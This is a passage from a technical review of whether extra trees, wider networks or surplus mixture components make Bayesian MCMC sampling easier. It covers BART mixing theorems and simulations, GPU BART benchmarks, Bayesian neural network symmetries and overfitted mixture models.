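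But by the same calculation, raising the temperature also weakens the posterior's penalty on complexity. At T = 1, a best ensemble is about 1,000 times as probable as an equally accurate one with one extra degree of freedom. At T = 3, it is only about ten times as probable. A sampler with a fixed temperature above 1 therefore draws from a distribution that puts more probability on needlessly complex ensembles than the posterior does.

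Tan and colleagues show that both effects can be limited as n grows. If T equals (log n)^β for some β between 0 and 1, the log of the mixing time is at most of order (log n)^(1−β), so mixing time grows more slowly than any power of n. The tempered distribution still concentrates on the best ensembles, but more slowly than the original posterior does. This theorem requires swap moves and at least as many trees as additive parts, which is a far weaker condition than requiring twice as many trees as structures.

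Simulated tempering would avoid changing the target by letting the sampler switch between temperatures and keeping only the draws made at T = 1. According to Tan and colleagues, Angelopoulos and Cussens proposed this for single trees in 2005, but no one has investigated it for BART.

### From the theorems to BART in practice

The assumption of discrete features matters most for the upper bound. With continuous features, BART usually allows splits at the observed values, so the number of possible tree structures grows with the data, and no fixed number of trees could stay above twice the number of structures. The proofs also require the number of examples in every possible leaf to grow with n, which fails when new data create new leaves.

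The assumption that the true function is additive is also strong. Most real relationships contain some interactions, and the theorem for pure interactions shows that these can change the conclusion. But most interactions are not pure. For example, if a lift raises prices on average and raises them more in tall buildings, a split on the lift alone improves the fit.

The modified sampler is probably a smaller concern. Tan and colleagues argue that choosing trees at random should make little difference, and in their simulations the new acceptance formula did not noticeably affect mixing or prediction. The formula does require more computation at every step, because the sampler has to evaluate a regression on the leaves of all the trees, while standard BART needs only the residuals for one tree.

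The bounds describe only the dependence on n. They leave out the effects of the number of features, the number of levels per feature and the prior, and they can require n to be exponentially large in some of these quantities before they apply. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that, for a given data set, adding trees or raising the temperature could make the sampler slower. Their lower bounds also concern the individual ensembles the sampler visits. The average of many imperfect ensembles may give good predictions before the sampler reaches any of the best ones.

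Within these limits, the two main theorems are direct evidence that surplus components can have computational value, because they compare the same kind of sampler on the same kind of data with few trees and with many. Tan and colleagues present the theorems as support for recent arguments "that there may be *computational* value in overparameterization", and cite the 2020 journal version of Bartlett, Long and colleagues' paper on benign overfitting. That paper is a poor fit because its theorem concerns prediction error, not computing time. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin's conjecture that overparameterization makes training tractable would have been a better citation, as would the experiments with spare neurons and the proofs for mixtures with surplus components.

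## How much do extra trees help BART in practice, and what do they cost?

The theorems don't determine whether a larger ensemble improves sampling on a given data set. Tan and colleagues also ran simulations with the standard BART sampler, using ensembles of 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 trees.

Four of their six data sets are real, including California house prices and satellite images. They simulated the other two from functions with interactions, which the theorem for additive functions doesn't cover. Training sets ranged from 200 to 10,000 examples (up to 5,000 for the satellite images). For each setting they ran eight independent chains, discarded the first 1,000 iterations of each as burn-in and kept the next 10,000. They repeated everything 25 times.

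### Do the chains agree?

Instead of timing the sampler, Tan and colleagues measured how well the eight chains agreed after this fixed number of iterations. They used the Gelman–Rubin statistic, R̂. Suppose each chain has N draws of some quantity. Let W be the average variance within a chain and V the variance of the chains' means. Then

R̂ = √((N − 1)/N + V/W).

If every chain has explored the same distribution, V is small and R̂ is close to 1. If the standard deviation of the chain means is half that of the draws within a chain, R̂ is about √1.25 = 1.12, just above the conventional limit of 1.1. In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) recommend a limit of 1.01 and at least four chains, because R̂ can fall below 1.1 well before the chains converge.

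R̂ is computed from a single number for each draw, and Tan and colleagues used the draw's root mean squared error on a held-out test set. Chains can have the same test error and still disagree seriously. For example, if small and large flats are equally common, a chain that overprices small flats by 10,000 has the same error as one that overprices large flats by 10,000. R̂ can also miss differences in spread. In a simulation by Vehtari and colleagues, the usual R̂ did not detect that one of four chains had only a third of the variance of the others.

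A high R̂ can also make a problem look worse than it is, because R̂ is a ratio. If the chains' average test errors have a standard deviation of only 0.001 and the standard deviation within each chain is 0.0005, R̂ is 2.2. Most users would not care about such a small difference in prediction error.

### More trees, higher temperatures and better starts

With the default settings, R̂ rose with the number of training examples on all six data sets, though by very different amounts. Tan and colleagues then changed one setting at a time:

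| Change | Rise of R̂ with sample size | Coverage of 95% intervals | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| More trees | Consistently weaker | No clear pattern | Sometimes lowest at an intermediate number |
| Temperature of 2 or 3, or falling from 3 to 1 | Weaker | Closer to 95% | Often best at temperature 1, but not always with the most data |
| Burn-in of 5,000 or 10,000 iterations | Sometimes stronger | Worse | Almost unchanged |
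| Start from a fitted XGBoost model (20 trees) | Stronger | Worse | Better |

Adding trees produced the trend the theorems predict, in the standard sampler and on data that need not be additive. But it did not reliably improve predictions or intervals.

A longer burn-in can make R̂ worse. Tan and colleagues suggest that this happens because each chain gets stuck near a different group of good ensembles. A longer burn-in then removes the variable early draws, which lowers W, but leaves the chains as far apart as before. Starting from an XGBoost model seems to have a similar effect. The chains begin with good predictions but still differ from one another, so a better starting point does not fix poor mixing.

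The falling temperature gave the lowest R̂, but the formula may account for part of this. If the temperature was still falling during the retained iterations, the test errors of all the chains would drift together, which would raise W and lower R̂ without the chains agreeing any better. The version of R̂ that Vehtari and colleagues recommend detects such drift by splitting each chain in half and treating the halves as separate chains.

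Coverage is the share of test cases that fall inside their predicted intervals. For the real data, Tan and colleagues had to use intervals for new labels. These are wide partly because of noise, so their coverage can look good even when the sampler has explored the possible functions poorly. Intervals for the true function are a harder test. In an example by Pratola, a sampler with stuck tree structures produced 90% intervals that contained the true function only 54% of the time.

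The comparison also favours large ensembles because each iteration updates every tree once. Over the 10,000 retained iterations, a 500-tree sampler proposes five million moves and a 10-tree sampler proposes 100,000. The results show that larger ensembles mix better per iteration, but not that they mix better for the same amount of computation.

### A larger ensemble is a different model

Tan and colleagues note that adding trees changes the posterior as well as how the sampler explores it. Test error and coverage could therefore improve even if the sampler worked perfectly for both the smaller and larger ensembles.

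Adding trees also changes the prior, which can affect R̂. The prior standard deviation of a leaf value is 0.25/√m, where m is the number of trees. As m grows, this shrinks, so a useless split does less damage to the fit and the sampler accepts it more easily.

For example, take 10,000 examples with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 on the rescaled labels. Suppose the sampler proposes to split an empty tree into two equal halves, and the mean residual is zero in both. The split multiplies the likelihood by

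√(1 + 2a)/(1 + a), where a = 5,000 × (0.25²/m)/0.1².

This is 0.025 with 10 trees and 0.18 with 500. The tree prior favours the split by a factor of 11, as before, so the sampler accepts the split 28% of the time with 10 trees and every time with 500. The tighter leaf prior lowers the barrier by itself, even without spare trees to provide a way around it.

The theorems isolate the effect of spare trees by keeping the leaf prior fixed as the number of trees changes. The simulations don't keep it fixed, and doing so would create another problem, because the prior variance of the whole sum would then grow with the number of trees. A fairer test would compare short runs of each ensemble with a very long, well-mixed reference run of the same ensemble, so that the distance between them measured only sampling error.

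### From 200 to 2,000 trees

Petrillo (2024), in *Very Fast Bayesian Additive Regression Trees on GPU*, tested much larger ensembles on much more data. The software runs BART on a GPU up to 500 times faster than the previous fastest version ran on CPUs. The November 2026 revision compares 200 and 2,000 trees on six data sets with one to eleven million training examples. Each run used one chain of 2,000 iterations with only grow and prune moves.

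In the table, "tree life" is the share of the run that has passed since a tree was last pruned back to a single leaf, averaged over all trees. A value of 1 means the sampler practically never rebuilt a tree from scratch. The first three result columns show the result for 200 trees, followed by the result for 2,000. The last column shows the error and training time of XGBoost with early stopping.

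| Data | Test error | Training time (seconds) | Tree life | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand | 0.138, 0.131 | 19, 96 | 1.00, 0.80 | 0.119, 2.7 s |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 0.417, 0.403 | 74, 537 | 1.00, 0.95 | 0.397, 37 s |
| Radar traffic counts | 0.272, 0.227 | 25, 135 | 1.00, 0.96 | 0.208, 8.6 s |
| Zurich transport delays | 0.946, 0.945 | 60, 333 | 0.99, 0.57 | 0.942, 7.8 s |
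| Poker hands | 0.116, 0.076 | 18, 97 | 1.00, 0.92 | 0.044, 1.9 s |
| Simulated, 1,000 inputs | 0.790, 0.601 | 43, 223 | 1.00, 0.76 | 0.621, 51 s |

Runs with 2,000 trees took five to seven times as long as runs with 200. The average error fell on every data set, though on the Zurich data the change was well within the variation between runs. The sampler also accepted a larger share of its proposed moves. On the poker data, the share rose from 0.6% with 200 trees to 4.2% with 2,000. Petrillo says that 10% to 30% is typical for BART. With 2,000 trees, only the run on the Zurich data reached that range, at 12.5%, while the other five accepted between 4% and 6.4%.

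The number of empty trees relates more directly to the theory, because the escape route in the proof uses empty trees to build a better ensemble. With 200 trees, essentially none were empty on any of the six data sets. With 2,000, the average number of empty trees ranged from about 6 on the Higgs and poker data to 77 on the electricity data.

However, larger gains in mixing did not come with larger gains in prediction. Tree life fell most on the Zurich data, where the error hardly changed. On the radar data, the error fell by 17%, but tree life fell only from 1.00 to 0.96. Tree life is also an imperfect measure of mixing. Smaller trees are easier to prune back to a single leaf, so tree life can fall even if the sampler explores functions no better.

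On the radar data, a simpler explanation is that the 200-tree model had almost reached its maximum size. Petrillo's software allows at most 32 leaves per tree, and the 200 trees had about 30 each, or 5,900 in total. The 2,000 trees had only about ten each but almost 20,000 in total, so the larger model could describe traffic patterns in much finer detail. On the Higgs data, the trees in the 200-tree model were also close to the limit.

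Calibration hardly changed. On the four data sets with numerical labels, the share of new labels that fell inside the 50% intervals differed by less than three percentage points between the two ensemble sizes. On the radar data, both sizes gave intervals that were too wide, covering 66% and 68% of new labels.

XGBoost had a lower error than the 2,000-tree BART ensemble on all five public data sets and trained 14 to 52 times faster. BART did better than XGBoost only on the data set with 1,000 inputs, which Petrillo simulated expecting BART to do well with many inputs.

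### Memory

The software records which leaf of every tree each training example falls in, so it does not have to look this up at each iteration. The record takes one byte per example per tree. For the Higgs data, with eleven million examples, that is 2.2 gigabytes for 200 trees and 22 gigabytes for 2,000. Peak memory use was 3.2 gigabytes with 200 trees and 23.8 gigabytes with 2,000. The graphics processor had 48 gibibytes of memory, so 20,000 trees would not fit without dropping the record, and Petrillo estimates that dropping it would make training two to three times slower.

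### Choosing the number of trees

Petrillo argues that the best number of trees may grow as fast as the number of examples or inputs, whichever is larger, because a complicated function needs many leaves and BART samples well only when each tree is small. In simulations with one input for every 20 examples, the error of a 200-tree ensemble rose as the numbers of inputs and examples grew, until its predictions were useless. When the ensemble instead had one tree for every eight examples, the error stayed roughly level.

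A much older experiment suggests that more trees can also hurt. Chipman and colleagues fitted BART to 100 examples with 1,000 inputs, only five of which mattered. The default settings, with 200 trees, gave a median error of 1.48, compared with 0.99 for settings chosen by cross-validation. With 100 or 1,000 inputs, cross-validation picked 50 trees and a prior that favours lower noise in 60% of runs. Chipman and colleagues suggest that extra trees may hinder the search when there are many inputs to choose from. But they say the default noise prior also suited these data poorly, and the experiment does not separate its effect from that of the extra trees.

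Large ensembles can also make it harder to see which inputs matter. Chipman and colleagues found that with many trees, the splits use irrelevant inputs along with relevant ones, whereas with few trees, the limited number of splits favors the relevant inputs. This effect may depend on the software, since *Bayesian additive regression trees for probabilistic programming* (2022) reports that its measure of importance hardly depends on the number of trees.

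XGBoost can fit a model and find a good number of trees in a single run. Petrillo set aside a tenth of the training data and stopped adding trees once 50 more had not improved predictions on that tenth. The average number of trees ranged from about 700 to 4,500. BART fixes the number of trees at the start and keeps revising all of them, so testing another number requires another run. Chipman and colleagues compared 24 combinations of settings by cross-validation, which took 121 fits.

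As a faster alternative, the 2022 paper recommends estimating the cross-validation error from the posterior draws of a single run, but each number of trees still needs its own run. *An Infinite BART model* (2025) lets the sampler add trees as it goes, but it considers new trees separately for each training example, which would probably be slow with millions of examples. Petrillo concludes that BART has no fast method for choosing the number of trees, and that this is the main obstacle to using it on large data sets.

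### Other uses for the same computing time

Petrillo could have run the 200-tree sampler about five times longer, or run five separate chains, in the time that 2,000 trees took on the radar data. Neither Petrillo's study nor the simulations by Tan and colleagues include that comparison.

Running more iterations seems to be the least effective option when chains are stuck. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, discarding 10,000 iterations instead of 1,000 did not bring the chains closer together.

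The evidence for extra chains is stronger. Tan and colleagues describe an experiment by He and Hahn, who took 100 draws from each of 25 chains, all starting from ensembles built by a fast approximate method. The combined draws had lower error and higher coverage than 2,500 draws from one ordinary chain. The two setups also had different starting points, so the extra chains may not account for all of the gain. Combining stuck chains also doesn't give a correct sample of the posterior, because each chain gets equal weight regardless of how probable the ensembles around it are.

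Another option is to propose better moves. *Particle Gibbs for Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (Lakshminarayanan, Roy and Teh, 2015) does this by replacing a whole tree at once. The sampler grows nine new candidates from the root, alongside a copy of the current tree. At each stage it tends to copy candidates that fit the residuals well and drop the others. It then picks one of the finished trees. The current tree has to stay among the candidates so that the sampler still targets the correct posterior.

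The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would contain as much information as the correlated draws from the chain. The first test measured it for a single tree on data with 2^D clusters, each with its own average label. With D = 3, a thousand draws gave an effective sample size of 763 for the standard sampler and 667 for particle Gibbs. With D = 4, the standard sampler's effective sample size fell to 14 because it could no longer rearrange the deeper trees, while that of particle Gibbs was 687.

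Particle Gibbs takes longer per iteration, so a fair comparison has to count computing time. The table shows results for 200-tree ensembles with 2,000 training examples:

| Data | Inputs | Standard moves | Grow and prune only | Particle Gibbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 6 | 2.0 | 48.8 | 16.7 |
| Release years of songs | 90 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 14.1 |
| CT scans | 384 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

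*Effective draws per 1,000 seconds*

Particle Gibbs was about two to three times as efficient as the best alternative on the two data sets with many inputs, but a third as efficient on the house-price data. All three samplers had very similar test errors. Better proposals can therefore have computational value without changing the model, which is hard to show for extra trees.

Petrillo objects that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues made the problem hard for the standard sampler by forcing trees to be deep or keeping their number fixed, when they could have used more trees. This is a fair criticism of the single-tree test, but it depends on more trees solving the problem with less computation, which neither paper measures. The effective sample sizes also come from individual chains, and Vehtari and colleagues warn that such figures can be far too high when a chain has explored only one of several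 separate regions.

*GS-BART* (2025) calculates the posterior probability of every tree that one split or merge could produce and uses these probabilities to choose the next tree. It therefore never rejects a move, but it has to evaluate all those trees. *Multilevel regression trees with application to wildfires in the American west* (2026) runs chains at several temperatures in parallel and exchanges trees between neighbouring chains. Exchanging all the parameters at once appeared to mix poorly, probably because the other parameters had adapted to their own chain's temperature, so the final algorithm exchanges only individual trees. Its model is a set of related single trees, not a sum of trees, so the method would need further testing on BART.

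## Does redundancy make other Bayesian posteriors easier to sample?

Two BART chains can hold different trees that add up to the same function, so their parameters can differ while their predictions are identical. Bayesian neural networks have far more of this redundancy. They place a prior on a network's weights and average the predictions of many networks drawn from the posterior. "Easier to sample" could then mean that a chain moves more freely among the weights, or that the average prediction becomes accurate after fewer steps, and one can improve without the other.

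### Many weights, one function

If two neurons in a hidden layer swap all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network's output stays the same. A layer of 16 neurons can be ordered in 16! ≈ 2 × 10¹³ ways. With the tanh activation, flipping the signs of all of a neuron's weights also has no effect, so a network with two such layers has about 2 × 10³⁶ equivalent settings of its weights. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the output unchanged.

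Researchers have generally considered these symmetries harmful, as Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) recount in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*. The symmetries split the posterior into many peaks, and a sampler may never cross the low-probability regions between them. For prediction, however, it doesn't matter which of several equivalent peaks a chain visits.

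The smallest example is a linear network with one input and one hidden unit, f(x) = w₁w₂x. Suppose the true slope is 1. One chain stays near w₁ = w₂ = 1 and another near w₁ = w₂ = −1, and w₁ has a standard deviation of 0.1 within each chain. The R̂ of w₁ is then about 14, which signals a complete failure to mix. But the slope w₁w₂ is about 1 in both chains, so its R̂ can be close to 1.

### How a second unit joins the peaks

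To get from one peak to the other, a chain has to pass through a point where w₁ or w₂ is zero, which makes the network's slope zero. With 100 examples, an average squared input of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, a zero slope lowers the likelihood by a factor of about e⁵⁰⁰.

Kobialka and colleagues study the same network with M hidden units. Its slope is the dot product of a vector of M first-layer weights and a vector of M second-layer weights. If M = 2 and both vectors start at (1, 0), rotating them together keeps their dot product at 1 and their lengths fixed, so the likelihood and the density under a standard Gaussian prior stay constant. After half a turn, both vectors are at (−1, 0). The first unit's weights have changed sign without any loss of fit, because the second unit compensated whenever the first contributed less to the slope, much as spare trees do in BART.

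As M grows, each weight also becomes less constrained. Given a total slope of β, the covariance between the two weights of one unit is β/M, and the variance of each weight approaches its prior variance. Plots of one unit's two weights show two separate curved regions for M = 1 and a single round cloud for large M.

A similar argument works for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Suppose we replace one neuron with k copies and multiply the incoming and outgoing weights of copy j by √ρⱼ, where the ρⱼ are nonnegative and sum to 1. Copy j then contributes a fraction ρⱼ of the original output, so the copies together produce the same output as the original neuron. Their squared weight norms also sum to the original squared norm. Every choice of the ρⱼ therefore has the same likelihood and the same prior density.

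Kobialka and colleagues prove that, close to these solutions, the shares follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for proportions. Its parameter is (p + 1)/2 for p inputs. With two copies and one input, every division is equally likely. With eight inputs and still two copies, each copy's share averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

The theorem assumes a fixed assignment of copies to original neurons. A single chain is unlikely to move between different assignments, as Kobialka and colleagues acknowledge, so the posterior can still have separate regions even when the network is redundant. The theorem describes the shape of the posterior around good solutions but does not bound the mixing time.

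### Ten million samples

They looked for this shape in larger networks. On a data set of aerofoil noise, they ran 10,000 chains on a network with four hidden layers of 16 neurons and kept 1,000 samples from each chain. In the middle layers, the pooled samples of individual weights closely resembled the Gaussian prior. In the first and last layers, the weights' distributions often had several peaks or were very concentrated. Eight million samples from a much smaller network on the same data formed clearly separated regions.

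However, a smooth pooled plot does not show that any chain crossed from one region to another. A given weight can belong to a neuron that plays any of 16 roles in its layer, depending on where the chain started. Even if every chain stayed in one region, pooling 10,000 of them would fill in much of the gap between the values that the weight takes in different roles.

The results for predictions are more useful for deciding how long to sample. Kobialka and colleagues measured the average log density that the pooled prediction gave to test labels. It rose quickly over the first 10 to 20 chains and slowly after that, even though those first chains had visited a negligible share of the equivalent settings. On the aerofoil data, ten chains scored 0.77, compared with 0.03 for a deep ensemble of 125 networks that took about the same computing time. Sampling around each solution was therefore worthwhile,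 but this comparison doesn't show whether a wider network would have needed fewer samples.

### Wider networks can also trap the sampler

In a network with a single positive input and no offsets, a ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its first-layer weight is negative. If all M neurons output zero, the likelihood has zero gradient, so a gradient-based sampler can't use the data to choose a direction. Kobialka and colleagues point out that if the weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, this happens with probability 2^(−M). The probability falls from 50% for one neuron to 0.4% for eight, and is negligible for 64.

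Earlier experiments found the opposite trend. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, used the No-U-Turn Sampler, a standard gradient-based method, and counted the chains that predicted better than linear regression. For each combination of network and data set they ran 72 chains of 8,000 samples. The table gives the range over two of the data sets:

| Hidden layers | ReLU | tanh |
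|---|---|---|
| One layer of 8 neurons | 69–88% | 100% |
| One layer of 64 | 8–17% | 53–56% |
| Two layers of 16 | 0–6% | 92–97% |
| Three layers of 32 | 0% | 31–39% |

The 2^(−M) argument covers only one way a chain can get stuck. Sommer and colleagues suggest that failures also occur because the prior variance of each weight stays fixed as the layers grow. The output of a single layer of 64 neurons then has eight times the prior variance of the output of a layer of eight, so chains tend to start with much worse predictions. As in the BART simulations, adding components changed the model as well as how the chains moved through its posterior.

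Width can make sampling easier if the weights are rescaled. Pezzetti and Favaro (2024), in *Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks*, transform the weights and use a sampler that proposes each move by shrinking the current values and adding Gaussian noise. They prove that the acceptance probability approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever the step size. A chain that can take large steps without rejection should move quickly, so this is some of the clearest theoretical support for a computational benefit from width. But the theorem does not bound mixing time, and it describes the limit of very wide networks.

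### Starting from trained networks

Sommer and colleagues avoid the bad starting points by first training an ordinary deep ensemble and then starting one chain from each member. They tested this on ReLU networks with two layers of 16 neurons, with only 100 warm-up steps. These are the average log densities of the test labels, where higher is better:

| Data | Deep ensemble | 10 samples | 1,000 samples |
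|---|---|---|---|
| Aerofoil noise | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Bike rentals | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Concrete strength | −0.08 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Building energy | 1.93 | 1.91 | 2.06 |
| Protein structure | −1.05 | −0.78 | −0.75 |
| Yacht resistance | 2.55 | 2.97 | 3.08 |

On four of the six data sets, most of the gain came from the first ten samples. The chains can't have travelled far in so few steps, so the benefit probably comes from averaging over the neighbourhood of each trained network. However, a short run could also increase the error. On the concrete data, the average test error was 0.32 for the ensemble, 0.70 with 100 samples and 0.31 with 1,000.

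The method reaches good weights but doesn't solve the problem of moving between distant groups of them. In a seven-layer network, Sommer and colleagues found that first-layer weights formed disconnected clusters, while weights in the middle layers spread out and overlapped. They conjecture that first-layer neurons are tied to particular inputs, whereas middle-layer neurons can exchange roles more freely.

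Sommer and colleagues also found that chains could differ substantially in their predictions even when the pooled intervals were well calibrated, so the chains were not just visiting relabelled copies of one network. They argue that a convergence check should not penalize these differences, because visiting several modes is what makes the pooled prediction good, and they monitor each chain separately. This approach is reasonable for getting good predictions, but it cannot show that the pooled samples represent the posterior, because pooling gives every stuck chain equal weight, as it does in BART.

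### A good path between two networks may be too narrow

Even when a path connects two good networks, the networks around that path may predict badly. Ryum and Kang (2026) show this in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*. They trained ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10 at the standard width and at 8, 16 and 32 times that width. They approximated each network's posterior by giving every weight an independent normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation.

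They trained six such posteriors per width, from different random seeds, and compared them in three pairs. They moved all the means and standard deviations in a straight line from one member of each pair to the other. At each of 25 points along the line, they tested both the network whose weights equal the means and the average prediction of 128 networks sampled around it. The barrier is the largest amount by which the test loss exceeds a straight line between the losses at the two ends.

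As width grew, the barrier for the mean network fell, but the barrier for the averaged prediction stayed large. At 16 and 32 times the standard width, sampling around the midpoint lost about 54 percentage points more accuracy than sampling around the ends.

Ryum and Kang trace this to each layer's weaker output at the midpoint. There, a layer's weights are the average of network A's and network B's, and its input mixes both networks' signals. In wide networks, A's weights respond almost only to A's part of the input, and B's weights to B's part. For an input of a given size, the squared output is therefore about a quarter of what it is in A or B. The random variation in the weights is just as large as in A or B, so the noise is about four times as large relative to the squared output. The measured median ratio was 3.9 at 16 times the standard width and 3.8 at 32 times.

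Halving the standard deviations at the midpoint, and reducing them by less towards the ends, should therefore help. This removed most of the barrier after the predictions' confidence was recalibrated. Without recalibration, it reduced the barrier from 1.66 to 0.90 at 16 times the standard width and from 1.59 to 0.72 at 32 times.

The path thus runs through good networks, but the region around it is narrower than at the ends. A sampler visits regions in proportion to their total probability, which depends on their volume as well as the fit at their centre. If a region is half as wide in each of 100 directions, its volume is smaller by a factor of about 10³⁰, so a sampler may almost never pass through it.

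The experiment ran no MCMC, so it does not establish that samplers get stuck in wide networks. The fitted standard deviations were nearly the same for all weights in a layer, and a true posterior could have a different shape around the path. The experiment also tested only straight paths. In the two-unit linear network, the straight line between the peaks passes through a slope of zero, while the rotation keeps the slope at 1. Curved paths might connect the averaged predictions too.

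### Surplus mixture components: empty or merged?

A mixture model with more components than the true distribution can reproduce that distribution exactly in two ways. A surplus component can have zero weight, in which case its centre can be anywhere, or it can coincide with a true component and share its weight in any proportion.

*Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models* (Rousseau and Mengersen, 2011) shows that whether surplus components empty out, meaning their weights go to zero, or merge with others depends on the prior. The theorem covers priors under which the density of the weights p₁, p₂, … is roughly proportional to the product of the terms pⱼ^(α−1), so a small α favours weights near zero. If each component has d parameters of its own, then as the number of examples n grows, surplus components empty out when α < d/2 and merge with others when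 α > d/2.

The threshold comes from how much prior probability lies close enough to each solution that the data cannot rule it out:

| Surplus component | What must be small | Prior probability, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Its weight, at most about n^(−1/2) | n^(−α/2) |
| Merged | Its distance from a true component, at most about n^(−1/4) | n^(−d/4) |

The allowed distance is larger because the errors of two merged components can largely cancel. This cancellation creates the same flatness that slows gradient EM. If the centre and width of each curve are unknown, d = 2. With α = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, the probability of emptying a component is then about 0.63, and the probability of merging two is about 0.01.

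Merged components can be slow to sample, but this is often harmless. Ascolani, Manildo and Zanella (2025), in *A fast non-reversible sampler for Bayesian mixture models*, analyse the usual sampler, which reassigns one data point at a time. When no data favour a particular division, the component sizes wander at random and need about n² updates to cover their range. Two merged components behave roughly this way because any division of their points fits equally well. For the same reason, the division hardly affects predictions.

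The slowness does matter when components overlap but differ. Ascolani and colleagues simulated 2,000 points from two curves with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. After 150 updates per point, most of 100 runs were still far from putting 90% of the points in the larger group. Their alternative sampler reached the right division much faster, without any surplus components. It keeps moving points in one direction between a pair of components until it rejects a move. Their analysis of the case without data suggests that this sampler needs about n updates instead of n².

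Redundancy can also merge separate peaks in a posterior. In *Sampling for Bayesian Mixture Models*, Mou, Ho and colleagues (2019) study a mixture of two equally weighted curves centred at θ and −θ. Changing the sign of θ leaves the mixture unchanged, so the posterior has two mirror-image peaks when the curves are well separated. In a ten-dimensional simulation, the peaks merged when both true centres were at zero, where one curve would have been enough. For separated curves, Mou and colleagues add a move that reflects θ through zero, and prove that the mixing time then grows only polynomially with the dimension and the separation. The reflection is necessary for exploring both peaks but does not change the predicted density.

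### Why empty components still need tempering

The empty solution appeals to analysts who want to know how many groups there are, because they can count the components that contain data. In *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components*, van Havre, White and colleagues (2015) use a very small α for this purpose, but find that the posterior then has isolated peaks with almost no probability between them.

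The sampler draws the components' weights given the current assignment of points. An empty component gets an average weight of about α/n. With α = 2⁻³⁰ and n = 200 points, that is about 5 × 10⁻¹², so the component almost never receives a point and can't help rearrange the other components.

Van Havre and colleagues therefore run 25 or 30 chains with values of α from 30 down to nearly zero. At the largest values, all the components stay in use and the chains can rearrange them more easily. Neighbouring chains sometimes exchange states, with a probability that depends only on the priors for the weights. The final samples come only from the chain with the smallest α.

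They tested this by fitting ten-component mixtures to data simulated from four mixtures with two or three components each. With 200 points, the final chain had the correct number of occupied components in every retained iteration of all four tests. With 100 points, it had the correct number in only 13%, 33%, 22% and 0% of iterations, usually because it settled on a mixture with fewer components. In the last test, the sample happened to contain no points from the rarest component.

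These tests don't compare ten components with three given equal computing time, so they are not evidence that the extra components saved time. They also show why spare components are less useful here than in BART. BART's prior favours a tree with one split over an empty tree, so the sampler can easily start using an empty tree, whereas the prior that empties a mixture component also keeps it empty.
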